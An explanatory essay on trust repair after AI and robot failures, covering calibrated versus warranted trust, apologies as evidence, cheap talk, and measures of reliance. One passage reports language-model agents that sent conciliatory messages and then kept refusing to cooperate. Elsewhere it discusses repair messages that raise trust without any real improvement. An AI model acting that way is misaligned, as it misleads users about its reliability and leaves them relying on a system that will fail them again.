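# Trust repair after AI and robot failures, and whether the restored trust is warranted

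## What trust, reliance and reliability mean here

Trust repair is anything that a robot or AI system, or the company behind it, does after a failure to raise its users' trust again. Most often it is a message, such as an apology or a promise to do better. Psychologists first studied how such messages work between people, and researchers in human–robot interaction (HRI) then tested them when they came from machines. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) traces the study of apologies by machines to work on service robots that broke down on the job. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) found 22 studies that reported how attempts at repair affected people interacting with a physical robot.

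Suppose an image classifier, a program that labels photographs, labels an octopus as a snake. The user sees the mistake immediately, and the program apologizes: "I'm sorry, I got that wrong." It then labels a photograph of a ptarmigan, a northern grouse she has never seen, and she accepts the label. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports a similar experiment, in which 300 people judged a simulated AI's labels for animals or for geometric shapes.

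Whether she is right to use the program again depends on whether it now names birds well and whether that has anything to do with her going back to it. The apology alone doesn't justify her return, because the program could give the same apology even if nobody had fixed the fault.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people use automation, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. By this definition, the woman in the example had no need to trust the program about the octopus, which she could recognize herself, but she did need to trust it about the ptarmigan. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) criticize much research practice on these grounds in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*,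 arguing that an experimenter who asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Pareek and colleagues created uncertainty by mixing familiar animals with obscure ones, and familiar shapes with invented ones that no participant could know. It is less clear how much participants in a survey experiment stand to lose from a wrong answer.

Reliance is what the user does, such as following the system's advice, accepting its answer or handing it a task. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who delegates prediction to a medical AI by accepting its predictions. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an act, using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances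 often don't allow it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a tired clerk with two hundred photographs left may rely on a program she doesn't trust, accepting every label it gives.

Researchers differ on where trust ends and reliance begins. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as a continuous process of setting and updating a policy for dealing with another agent in risky situations, a definition much closer to behaviour. Esterwood and Robert sorted their 22 studies by outcome and counted both questionnaire scores and acts such as compliance as trust. A report that "trust recovered" may therefore mean that people said they felt better about a robot or that they went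 back to following its instructions. Pareek and colleagues measured both participants' agreement with each label and their answers to a trust questionnaire after each phase.

### Reliability and calibration

Reliability is how often a system is right on the tasks in question. The tasks matter because a classifier may be nearly perfect on cats and very poor on grouse. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts cases into two classes and gets only half of them right, the same as guessing at random. Its mistakes follow a pattern, so it scores some groups of loan applicants well and others badly. A loan officer who knows the pattern can trust the model on the groups it handles well and ignore it on the rest, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for the particular thing a user expects a system to do, and they insist that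 anyone who discusses trust in an AI has to state the contract.

Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Undertrust is now the more common word for the second, and it is clearer because a person can trust a machine a fair amount and still trust it too little. Overtrust leads to misuse, which is relying on the system where one shouldn't. Lee and See give the example of pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a broken navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, which is rejecting help that would have been useful. For this they cite paper mills where operators rejected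 automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Trust can match a system's capability on average and still be misplaced in particular cases. A user who accepts sixty out of a hundred labels from a classifier that gets sixty right may have accepted the wrong sixty. Lee and See therefore add two terms to calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, and it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether users trust the right part of the system at the right moment, such as its labels for cats but not its labels for grouse. An apology could do well on calibration and badly on resolution. If it restores trust to the same level whether or not the system has improved, trust no longer depends on capability, and any match between the two is a coincidence.

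Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Two decades later, this is close to the standard view. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) repeats that calibrating trust is often more desirable than maximising it. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) treat the top answer on a seven-step scale, "I trust it completely", as a possible sign of overtrust. The idea is sound, but whether complete trust is too much depends on how well the system works, which a questionnaire for users cannot measure. Their respondents had only watched short videos about face recognition and biometric payment.

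### Warranted trust

Trust can also be at the right level for the wrong reason. Jacovi and colleagues call a user's trust in a system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that changing the system's ability to keep its contract would change the user's trust. If no such change would affect the user's trust, the trust is unwarranted.

Their example is a program with a handsome interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the program because of its interface will often be right. But if the model were replaced with a worse one and the interface stayed the same, her trust would not change.

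An apology can also produce trust that is calibrated but unwarranted. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same classifier, and both correctly expect it to be right nine times in ten. Ana bases her expectation on testing it with fifty photographs she could identify herself, while Ben bases his on an apology he found sincere. Ben's trust does him no harm while the classifier stays that accurate. Jacovi and colleagues grant that a trustworthy model can attract unwarranted trust, and that such trust is never betrayed. But if the company releases a version that is right only six times in ten, Ana will notice if she keeps checking, whereas Ben has no reason to change his mind as long as the apologies seem as sincere as before.

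The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between calibrated and warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues note that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) reports "appropriate", "calibrated" and "warranted" as three words for the same thing. Ben's case shows why calibration and warrant differ: calibration compares a person's level of trust with the system's trustworthiness, whereas warrant concerns what produced that trust.

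Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources from which warranted trust might come after a failure. The first is the system's reasoning. The user comes to understand how the system actually reaches its answers and has good reason to approve of the method. An explanation of a failure aims to build this kind of trust, and it works only if the explanation is true and the user knows enough to judge it. The second source is a record of right answers on cases like the ones the user will face. A doctor earns trust in both ways, by citing respectable studies and by a long history of correct diagnoses.

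They also propose measuring how much people trust a system, changing its real trustworthiness by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Pareek and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simulated AI that was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Participants relied on it less as it got worse, and their trust partly recovered as it improved, so some of that trust was warranted. Before the final phase, however, different groups saw different messages, or none. Trust ended highest after a notice that the model had changed and lowest after a denial. Because accuracy in that phase was the same for every group, the messages must have caused the difference.

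The messages did not necessarily mislead anyone, since the AI really had improved and people who saw no message may have ended up trusting it too little. But no group saw a message while the AI stayed as bad as before, so the experiment can't show whether the update notice would have raised trust in an unrepaired system just as much.

The participants could not check the AI's answers about the obscure animals, so they judged it by its record on familiar ones. This is a sensible way to base trust on actual performance, but it works only as long as the AI's accuracy on familiar animals, such as cats, rises and falls with its accuracy on obscure ones, such as ptarmigans.

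These definitions assume that somebody can tell when the system is right. Benk and Sokol object that often nobody can. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming, and an AI tool correctly tells her which path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about which path was shorter, but that is almost no evidence about whether she decided well. Benk and Sokol add that an AI adviser may change what a user wants, and with it the standard for judging the advice. They accept calibration for problems with clear goals and checkable answers. Mislabelling an octopus or leaving a parcel at the wrong door is a failure on that sort of problem. When a chatbot has given someone bad advice about a marriage, reliability is much harder to define, and so is everything defined in terms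 of it.

### Repair messages and dampening

Research on robots mostly studies four kinds of message. Esterwood and Robert listed these four, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) still does. The sample sentences for them below come from Esterwood and Robert. Pareek and colleagues added the update notice, and its sample wording is only illustrative.

- An apology expresses regret and admits fault, openly or by implication: "I'm sorry I did that."
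- A denial rejects the blame and puts it somewhere else: "I didn't mess up ... something else must have happened."
- An explanation gives the reason for the failure: "I see, my sensors were not calibrated so I missed the object."
- A promise states a good intention about the future: "I promise I'll do this correctly next time."
- A notice of an update tells the user that the software has changed: "We have installed a new model for naming animals."

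Apologies were the most common repair strategy, appearing in 12 of Esterwood and Robert's 22 studies, compared with three for promises. Single studies tested other strategies, including compensation and gaslighting.

In practice, one message can combine several kinds of trust repair. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives a short and a long explanation for a robot that took a parcel to the wrong room. The short one was "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery". The long one blamed a smudge on the cameras, added that a member of staff had cleaned the lens, and concluded that the mistake would not recur. It therefore combined an explanation, a report of a repair and a promise. The report of a repair matters most for whether restored trust is warranted, because it is a claim about the robot that is either true or false, whereas "I'm sorry for the mistake"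 includes no claim about the lens.

Harland and colleagues break the human apology into twelve components, which they illustrate with a waiter who looks at his phone and spills coffee on a customer's book. Among other things, he says sorry, takes the blame, explains, resolves to keep the phone away and offers a new book. In the component they call demonstration, he actually replaces the book and puts the phone away. Harland and colleagues also point out that an apology can help the injured party set their trust at the right level by showing them what went wrong and what to expect. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* describes work in which a robot learned quickly from its error, and people were readier to trust it again when its apology came with visible improvement.

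Trust dampening deliberately lowers trust that is too high, for instance through a warning or a display of low confidence. De Visser and colleagues draw trust repair and dampening as arrows on a chart of perceived against actual trustworthiness. Repair moves people who trust too little up to the line where perceived and actual trustworthiness match, and dampening moves people who trust too much down to it.

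It can be hard to tell whether trust should be raised or lowered after a failure. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 60 of every 100 unfamiliar animals. A user who first expected it to get 95 right sees some errors and lowers her estimate to 75. A questionnaire would record damaged trust, and a designer might respond with an apology, but she still trusts the program too much and should lower her estimate further. Something similar does happen. De Visser and colleagues describe an early study of people working with unmanned vehicles in which trust grew with experience even though the robot made many mistakes.

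### Four outcomes after a failure

Whether the period after a failure ends well depends on whether the system is now good enough for the task and whether the user relies on it again.

| | The user relies on it again | The user does not rely on it again |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has improved enough** | Success: restored reliance that the system deserves | Failure: disuse, and the benefit of the improvement is lost |
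| **The system has not improved** | Failure: misuse, and the next error is on its way | Success: the user was right to stop |

The word "enough" is needed because a classifier that improves from 40 right answers in 100 to 60 may still be unfit for the job. The table is also meant for failures that exposed a real weakness. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and the octopus was its one error, nothing needs to improve, and the user is right to keep using it.

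If trust and use return together, a study that measures only how much people trust the system afterwards would count the whole left-hand column as success. That includes the lower left cell, where a repair message has sent someone back to a system that will fail her again. The study would also count the lower right cell as a failed repair, although low trust is the correct response there. This is a concern because, of Esterwood and Robert's 22 studies, 19 looked at trust or behaviour that expresses it, and two looked at performance, such as how long the task took or how well the team did.

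The upper left cell also needs some care because it includes Ben. He went back to a good classifier because it apologized, and he would have gone back to a bad one that did the same. To distinguish him from Ana, an experimenter has to test both rows by giving the same message to some people whose system has improved and to others whose system has not.

The situation in the upper right cell is harmful. In a University of Michigan announcement of a later experiment, Connor Esterwood noted that a robot able to do better after a mistake may never get the chance, and his co-author Lionel Robert noted that people may work around it and perform worse as a result. Esterwood also said that a robot should master a new task before anyone tries to repair trust in it. Following this advice would keep people out of the lower left cell, but the reason he gave was that the robot may otherwise lose their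 trust for good.

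## Theories of when a message after a failure should change trust

When a classifier labels an octopus a snake, the user learns something about the classifier. Whether a later apology should change her trust again depends on when the program apologizes, and the size of the change can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### What an apology is worth as evidence

Suppose she thinks the classifier is either good, meaning right 90 times in 100, or poor, meaning right 60 times in 100. Before the octopus, she puts the probability that it is good at 0.8, so she expects 84 right answers in 100. A poor classifier is four times as likely to make an error as a good one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, one error therefore divides her odds that the classifier is good by four, from 4:1 to 1:1. She should now put the probability that it is good at 0.5 and expect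 75 right answers in 100.

Then the program apologizes. If good and poor programs both apologize after every error, she would have seen the apology either way, and her belief should stay at 0.5. If instead a message is three times as likely to come from a good classifier as from a poor one, her odds rise to 3 to 1, and her belief to 0.75. This might happen because companies write to users only after their engineers have traced the fault, and companies with good classifiers trace faults more often.

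How much a message after an error should change a user's belief that a classifier is good depends, for a given starting belief, only on the ratio between how often the message follows a good classifier's errors and how often it follows a poor one's. The message could follow 90 per cent of a good classifier's errors and 30 per cent of a poor one's, or 30 per cent and 10 per cent, and her belief would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 in both cases. Warm wording adds nothing if poor systems send equally warm messages. In practice she rarely knows the ratio and has to guess it from what she knows of the company.

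If a message after an error should raise a user's trust, then not receiving one should lower it. If trustworthy systems send the message after 90 per cent of errors and untrustworthy ones after 30 per cent, a user who sees an error and gets no message should lower her belief that the system is trustworthy from 0.5 to about 0.13. Averaged over everyone who sees an error, belief stays at 0.5. So no policy of sending messages can raise every user's trust after every failure, as long as users know the policy and reason correctly. If an apology does raise everyone's trust, the users either don't know the policy or don't reason this way.

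Checking a few answers often gives a user better evidence than a message does. Each right answer she verifies multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Three right answers raise her probability from 0.5 to 0.77, slightly higher than the message did, and a fourth raises it above the 0.8 she started with.

The reasoning so far assumes that the classifier stays the same, but the company may repair it. If companies turn poor classifiers into good ones in half the cases where a user has seen an error, her probability that the classifier is good should rise from 0.5 to 0.75, even without a message. An update notice can be evidence that a repair has happened, but only to the extent that the company sends such notices only when they are true. In general, a message meant to restore trust warrants more trust only to the extent that the decision to send it depends on the facts.

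### Cheap talk and costly apologies

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and could send it whether or not it is true. A program's "I'm sorry, I got that wrong" is close to pure cheap talk. A sender's later conduct can easily contradict its words. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents sometimes sent conciliatory messages and then kept refusing to cooperate.

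Cheap talk can still be honest under some conditions. *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) discusses a model in which female monkeys grunt to show that they approach in peace. The listener believes the grunts until one deceives her, and then never believes them again. A monkey that expects many more meetings with the same listener therefore loses more by lying than she gains. This works only if the listener notices the lie, and users who can't judge an AI's answers, such as those who can't tell a ptarmigan from a partridge, often won't.

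Where such checks are missing, a cost can do the work. Ohtsubo and Watanabe consider someone who has wronged a partner, by accident or on purpose. The wrong brought a one-off benefit, *b*ₑ. Each later round of cooperation would bring a smaller benefit, *b*꜀, and another round follows each time with probability *w*, which makes *w*/(1 − *w*) future rounds on average. An apology that costs *a* separates the sincere from the exploitative when

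*b*ₑ < *a* < *b*꜀ × *w*/(1 − *w*).

Suppose the one-off benefit is 10, each round of cooperation is worth 4, and *w*, the chance of another round, is 0.8. The partners can then expect four more rounds, worth 16. Someone who wants to keep the relationship will pay 12 to save it, but someone who was only after the 10 will not, so the victim can believe whoever pays. If *w* is 0.5, the future is worth only 4, and any apology costly enough to deter the second person is also too costly for the first. On this model, costly apologies can be honest only in relationships that both sides expect to last.

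Ohtsubo and Watanabe then tested whether people find costly apologies more sincere. In the first experiment, 60 Japanese students imagined a friend who returned a borrowed dictionary late and apologized, with or without buying them lunch. Since a lunch is pleasant in itself, a second experiment with 77 students used costs that brought the victim no benefit, such as cancelling a shift at work to apologize sooner. In the third, 42 students learned that an unseen partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen. All received the same handwritten line of apology, but half believed that the partner had paid 500 yen to send it. In all three experiments, students rated the costly apology about one standard deviation more sincere. In the third, 7 of the 21 students who received a free apology sent a complaint, compared with 1 of the 21 who received a costly one.

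The partner in the third experiment did not exist and nobody paid the 500 yen, so the students were responding to the appearance of a cost, which a designer can create. Sincerity is also narrower than trust. Ohtsubo and Higuchi state their finding in the title of their paper, *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*. In a small follow-up to the 2009 experiments, participants heard of a partner who had treated two people unfairly, then paid to apologize to one and apologized to the other for free. Those who received the paid apology found it more sincere, although both groups were judging a partner who had behaved in the same way. They seem to have read the cost as a sign of how much the partner valued them in particular. The classifier's user instead wants to know whether it can now identify birds.

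Among people, whether an apology helps restore trust depends on whether competence or integrity is in doubt. In an experiment summarized in *Promises and Lies*, Kim and colleagues showed participants a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. When the accusation was incompetence, she earned more trust by apologizing than by denying it, but when it was a breach of integrity, she earned more by denying it. Most classifier failures look like incompetence, so this result favours apology as a way of raising trust. But the participants judged a single candidate on her words, and the result does not show that candidates who apologize go on to file better tax returns.

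### Ho's model and the late taxis

*Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) models apologies between two parties, one of which knows more about its own quality than the other does. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) applies this model to a company and its customers. Only the company knows whether it is trustworthy. The customer sees a result that depends partly on the company and partly on luck, such as traffic. After a bad result, the company decides whether to apologize. The customer then revises her belief about the company, compares it with the alternatives, and stays or leaves.

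The company apologizes if the customers it keeps by doing so bring in more profit than the apology costs. If apologies cost too little, every company makes them and they convey nothing, as in the case where the user's belief stayed at 0.5. Apologies can separate good companies from bad ones only if at least one of three conditions holds: apologizing costs good companies less, good companies gain more from keeping a customer, or good and bad companies fail in different circumstances. Halperin and colleagues think the second condition is the most likely to hold where customers return often. Customers of a bad company eventually learn that it is bad, so it gains less from apologizing.

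Halperin and colleagues tested the theory on 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had arrived much later than estimated. An hour after the trip, riders received an apology by email, a $5 coupon, both or neither. An apology without a coupon had no reliable effect on spending in the first week and a slightly negative effect by day 84. A first apology with a coupon raised spending by one or two per cent, even after subtracting the coupon's cost. A third apology with a coupon, after a third late trip, lowered spending. The researchers explain the reversal by arguing that customers who accept an apology take it as a promise of better service, which another late trip breaks.

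The pattern fits the theory that money persuades people but words do not. But Uber assigned the treatments at random and served every group, so riders with a coupon had no better reason than riders without one to expect the next car on time. If the coupon raised anyone's trust in Uber's punctuality, that increase did not reflect any difference in punctuality. The coupon may not have raised trust at all, since it can bring riders back just to use the $5, and they may then keep riding out of habit.

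Halperin and colleagues predicted that an apology would have the least effect after a moderately late ride, where the company is probably to blame, and more after an extremely late one, where a storm probably is. Spending roughly followed that pattern, but the prediction doesn't follow from how they represent lateness. They use two bell curves of equal width, one for good companies and one for bad, and with such curves a later ride is always stronger evidence of a bad company. Their prediction requires adding events that make every company very late. A classifier's user faces the same problem with a bizarre error, which may come from a corrupted file or from a very poor classifier.

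### What could cost a machine or its maker something

Software can send the same apology to a million users for almost nothing. The software itself bears no cost, so any real cost falls on the company. That cost is evidence about the system's quality only if it is higher for a company whose system is poor.

Compensation can meet that condition. Suppose a company earns $1 for each label and pays the user $5 for each wrong one. On 100 labels, a good classifier makes 10 errors and leaves the company $50 ahead, while a poor one makes 40 and leaves it $100 behind. Any payment between $2.50 and $10 per error makes the good classifier profitable and the poor one unprofitable, so a standing offer in that range is evidence of quality. A single $5 coupon after one error is much weaker evidence, because it costs both companies the same amount. The offer also works only for errors that users notice,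 and a company whose investors cover its losses can keep up an unprofitable offer for some time.

A poor system loses customers when its true error rate is published. But a company can publish a false rate just as easily, so the figure is cheap talk until someone outside the company can check it and penalize a lie. To justify a change in trust, the rate must also cover the tasks the user will give the system.

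Restricting a system's use after a failure can be evidence that the company knows where the system fails, and it can also raise reliability directly. Imagine a classifier that labels 95 of 100 mammals correctly but only 25 of 100 birds, so it is right 60 times in 100 on an even mixture. If the company switches off bird labels until they pass a test, it gives up half its business, and the remaining answers are right 95 times in 100. A company that didn't know where its system fails would have to give up far more to achieve the same reliability. Users can see for themselves that the program no longer labels birds, so they don't have to judge anyone's sincerity.

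### Goodwill as a reserve

All of these models begin at the failure. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) starts earlier, with the history that a person and a robot share. Its central idea is relationship equity, an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill exists between two parties. De Visser and colleagues compare it to a bank, where each act by either party adds to or draws from the balance. The balance affects how the two prefer to work, and may lead them towards either informal understandings or explicit agreements about who does what.

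Trust calibration operates alongside the bank. Each party predicts how trustworthy the other will be, weighs the risk of the joint task and settles on a level of trust. After they work together, each adjusts that trust according to how wrong the prediction was. De Visser and colleagues call this process passive. In the active process, a party that knows it influences the other's trust tries to raise it through repair or lower it through dampening. Experimenters have since tested dampening separately. The theory assumes that both parties are benevolent and sincere, in which case trust that better matches trustworthiness helps the team. But a party that is neither can use the active process equally well, and de Visser and colleagues acknowledge that a party may use it to hamper calibration.

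The trust a user has built up before a failure is sometimes a record of the program's reliability. If the user who began at 0.8 checks eight labels and finds them all right, her belief rises to 0.99. The octopus error then lowers it only to 0.96, whereas without the eight labels it would have lowered it to 0.5. She is weighing one error against a longer record, though to an onlooker she seems to forgive the program out of goodwill.

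If the program instead greeted her by name and made eight good jokes, she might feel just as warmly towards it and excuse the octopus mistake just as readily, but a poor classifier could have made the same jokes. In their later paper, de Visser and colleagues define relationship equity as the cumulative result of the costs and benefits, including social and emotional ones, that two parties exchange. Ten right answers and ten pleasantries may add the same amount to that total, but only the right answers are evidence about whether the next label will be right.

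Goodwill is stronger evidence of reliability in people than in software. A considerate colleague is often careful with the work too, because both come from caring about the relationship. For the same reason, Ohtsubo and Watanabe's sincere apologizer is more likely to cooperate later. A classifier's politeness and accuracy have no such common source when one team writes the greetings and another trains the model. Some considerate acts do depend on how well the software works, though. A program that flags its own doubtful labels before the user finds the errors earns goodwill by doing something it could not do well without a way to detect its likely errors.

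Goodwill also has a legitimate use that doesn't require it to be evidence. A user who likes the program may try it again, at little risk, on photographs she can identify, and four right answers would put her belief back above 0.8. Without goodwill, she might have left for good and never learned that the program had improved. But goodwill gives her no reason to accept the ptarmigan identification unchecked.

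### Repair as persuasion

Real users don't calculate odds, and experiments on repair messages give mixed results. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, argue that the field lacked a theory. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, then a message meant to repair trust is an attempt at persuasion. Pak and Rovira therefore adapt a model from social psychology, Petty and Cacioppo's (1986) elaboration likelihood model, in which a message can persuade by two routes.

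A message works through the central route when it contains substantive information about the failure and the listener is motivated and able to think it through, as when a user follows and accepts an explanation. On the peripheral route, the listener takes a simple cue, such as an expression of regret, at face value. The route depends on the listener as well as the message. Pak and Rovira imagine a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a pothole and apologizes without explaining why. A passenger who sees the pothole supplies the explanation herself, so even a bare apology can work through the central route.

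Pak and Rovira draw several predictions from older research on persuasion. Trust repaired through the central route should last and hold up better after another failure, while trust repaired through the peripheral route should fade quickly. Repetition should strengthen an informative message and weaken an empty one, as listeners notice that it contains nothing. The third Uber apology fits this prediction and the idea of a broken promise equally well. High workload and low motivation should each push people onto the peripheral route, whatever the message contains. Pak and Rovira also expect older adults to take this route more often than younger ones.

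In an online simulation of an emergency evacuation guided by a robot, Robinette and colleagues found that apologies and promises restored trust when they came late but not when they came immediately after the failure. Pak and Rovira point out that the late messages also came closer to when the researchers measured trust. The early messages may have worked just as well but worn off by then. An experimenter could test this by measuring trust both right after the message and at the end.

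Other results fit the theory less well. In a study of self-driving cars by Kohn and colleagues, a plain apology raised trust and an explanation did not. Pak and Rovira classify that explanation as high in information, but suggest it failed because it may have lacked substantive detail. Where studies found no effect from an apology, they suggest that the effect had worn off or was too weak to measure. Interpretations this flexible let the theory explain almost any finding after the fact, and Pak and Rovira themselves call them highly speculative. None of the studies they discuss reported how able or motivated participants were, so the theory's main claim about individual differences has not been tested directly.

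Even if the theory is right, trust repaired through the central route isn't necessarily warranted. If a false explanation persuades an attentive user, the theory predicts that her trust will last longer than if she had only heard "sorry". Pak and Rovira expect centrally repaired trust to fall only slightly after a second failure, but the user at 0.75 should lower her belief to 0.43. Her belief should hold steady only if the explanation had predicted the new failure, for example if the robot's maker had warned that its cameras fail in fog and it then failed in fog. Pak and Rovira do state that repair should aim for accurate calibration, not the highest possible trust, but how long trust lasts is a poor measure of calibration.

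Some users don't think the message through. A tired clerk with two hundred photographs left may return to the classifier because it apologized, and would return just as readily after a false or empty explanation. Her renewed trust may fade within the hour, but by then she will have made her decisions about the next photographs. A better explanation won't help her much, because she isn't reading it closely.

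The clerk can still end up with warranted trust if the company sends notice of an update only after the new version has passed a test on the kinds of picture the old one got wrong. She glances at the notice and goes back to work. If the new version had failed the test, she would have seen no notice and stayed wary. Her trust therefore depends on whether the system improved, which is what Jacovi and colleagues require of warranted trust, although she never weighed the evidence herself. If the company starts sending the notice after every complaint, she will trust the system just as readily, but her trust will no longer be warranted, and she won't notice the change.

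## How to tell calibrated trust from higher trust

The clerk would answer a trust questionnaire the same way before and after the company began sending its notice in response to every complaint. Many of the usual measures of trust have this weakness, because they don't reflect how often the program is right or whether it has changed.

### Trust questionnaires

In a typical trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about a system, and researchers average the ratings. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on matching people's trust to what a system can do. Sixteen used a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Others used one of more than ten other scales, and some used only a single question.

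A trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy, such as 70 right answers out of 100, so the score alone can't show whether someone trusts a system too much. To make scores easier to interpret, Beltrão and colleagues had 938 people fill in a questionnaire and also pick one of seven phrases, from complete distrust to complete trust. They merged the seven phrases into four because neighbouring ones overlapped, and worked out which range of scores went with each. These ranges show how people who report a given level of trust tend to score, but not whether that trust is warranted.

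*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) linked trust ratings more directly to a program's performance. In the study, 418 people in the UK each saw 15 predictions from a program that classifies skin lesions. For each prediction, they rated their trust and its trustworthiness and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured the gap between these judgments and the program's actual performance on the cases that person saw. Participants barely distinguished between the three judgments, and their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The gap depended much more on which set of cases people saw than on what they had learned about the program beforehand. This could happen even if people didn't notice how good the program was, because the gap changes with accuracy even when ratings stay the same.

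Self-reports also predict people's behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI tended to follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the reports accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

### Agreement and weight of advice

Suppose the classifier now answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the animal in a photograph belongs to a protected species, and is right on 70 of 100 photographs. After a bad error the user is wary, and accepts 60 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Suppose that if the program apologizes, she then accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. If it instead gives a specific and true explanation, such as that it confuses two species in their winter coats, she accepts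 90 per cent of the right answers but still only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. These rates are invented so that the measures can be compared on the same behaviour.

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as follows:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions

Before the repair, she accepts 42 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so she agrees with 51 of 100 answers. She accepts 84 after the apology and 72 after the explanation. The 12 more answers she accepts after the apology than after the explanation are all wrong, so judging the repairs by agreement alone would wrongly favor the apology.

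The agreement fraction also counts cases where a person would have given the same answer without the system. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which a person whose first answer differed from the system's changed it to match. It doesn't show whether they were right to change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice, of which eight used the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction.

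When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a person counts 40 birds in a photograph, a program counts 60 and she settles on 55, the weight she gave its advice is 15/20, or 0.75. Moving to 55 was good judgment if there were 57 birds and poor judgment if there were 41, but the weight is 0.75 either way. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice.

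### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To bring in correctness, a researcher can count her responses to right and wrong answers separately.

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Before the repair, her over-reliance rate is 30 per cent and her under-reliance rate is 40 per cent. The apology and the explanation both cut under-reliance to 10 per cent, but the apology raises over-reliance to 70 per cent while the explanation leaves it at 30. Reporting only one rate would hide either the benefit or the harm of the apology. Of the 22 experiments, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

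Many researchers instead report accuracy, the share of her final decisions that are correct. Because the question has only two answers, she is correct whenever she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Her accuracy rises from 63 in 100 to 72 after the apology and to 84 after the explanation, so the explanation does better on this measure. But we can't tell from accuracy why the apology helped, which matters when the program changes.

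### The user's own first answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these rates confuse being misled with being wrong already. If a doctor and an AI both miss a tumour, the AI did not talk her out of anything. They therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and they count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. This gives two measures:

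relative AI reliance = cases where the user starts wrong, the AI is right and she ends right ÷ all cases where she starts wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = cases where she starts right, the AI is wrong and she ends right ÷ all cases where she starts right and the AI is wrong

Suppose the user writes down her own answers before seeing the program's, and never changes an answer that the program confirms. She is right on 35 of the 70 photographs that the program gets right, and on 24 of the 30 that it gets wrong. Before the repair, she accepts the program's answer on 7 of the 35 photographs where it is right and she was wrong, a relative AI reliance of 0.20. She keeps her own answer on 21 of the 24 where she was right and it is wrong, a relative self-reliance of 0.88. These figures are 0.80 and 0.38 after the apology, and 0.80 and 0.88 after the explanation.

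The over-reliance rate leaves out whether she had the right answer before she accepted a wrong one. Of the 9 wrong answers she accepted before the repair, 6 matched mistakes she had already made. Of the 21 she accepted after the apology, 15 replaced a correct answer of her own.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions in real experiments. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, though with wide margins of error. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of case occurs, which neither ratio includes.

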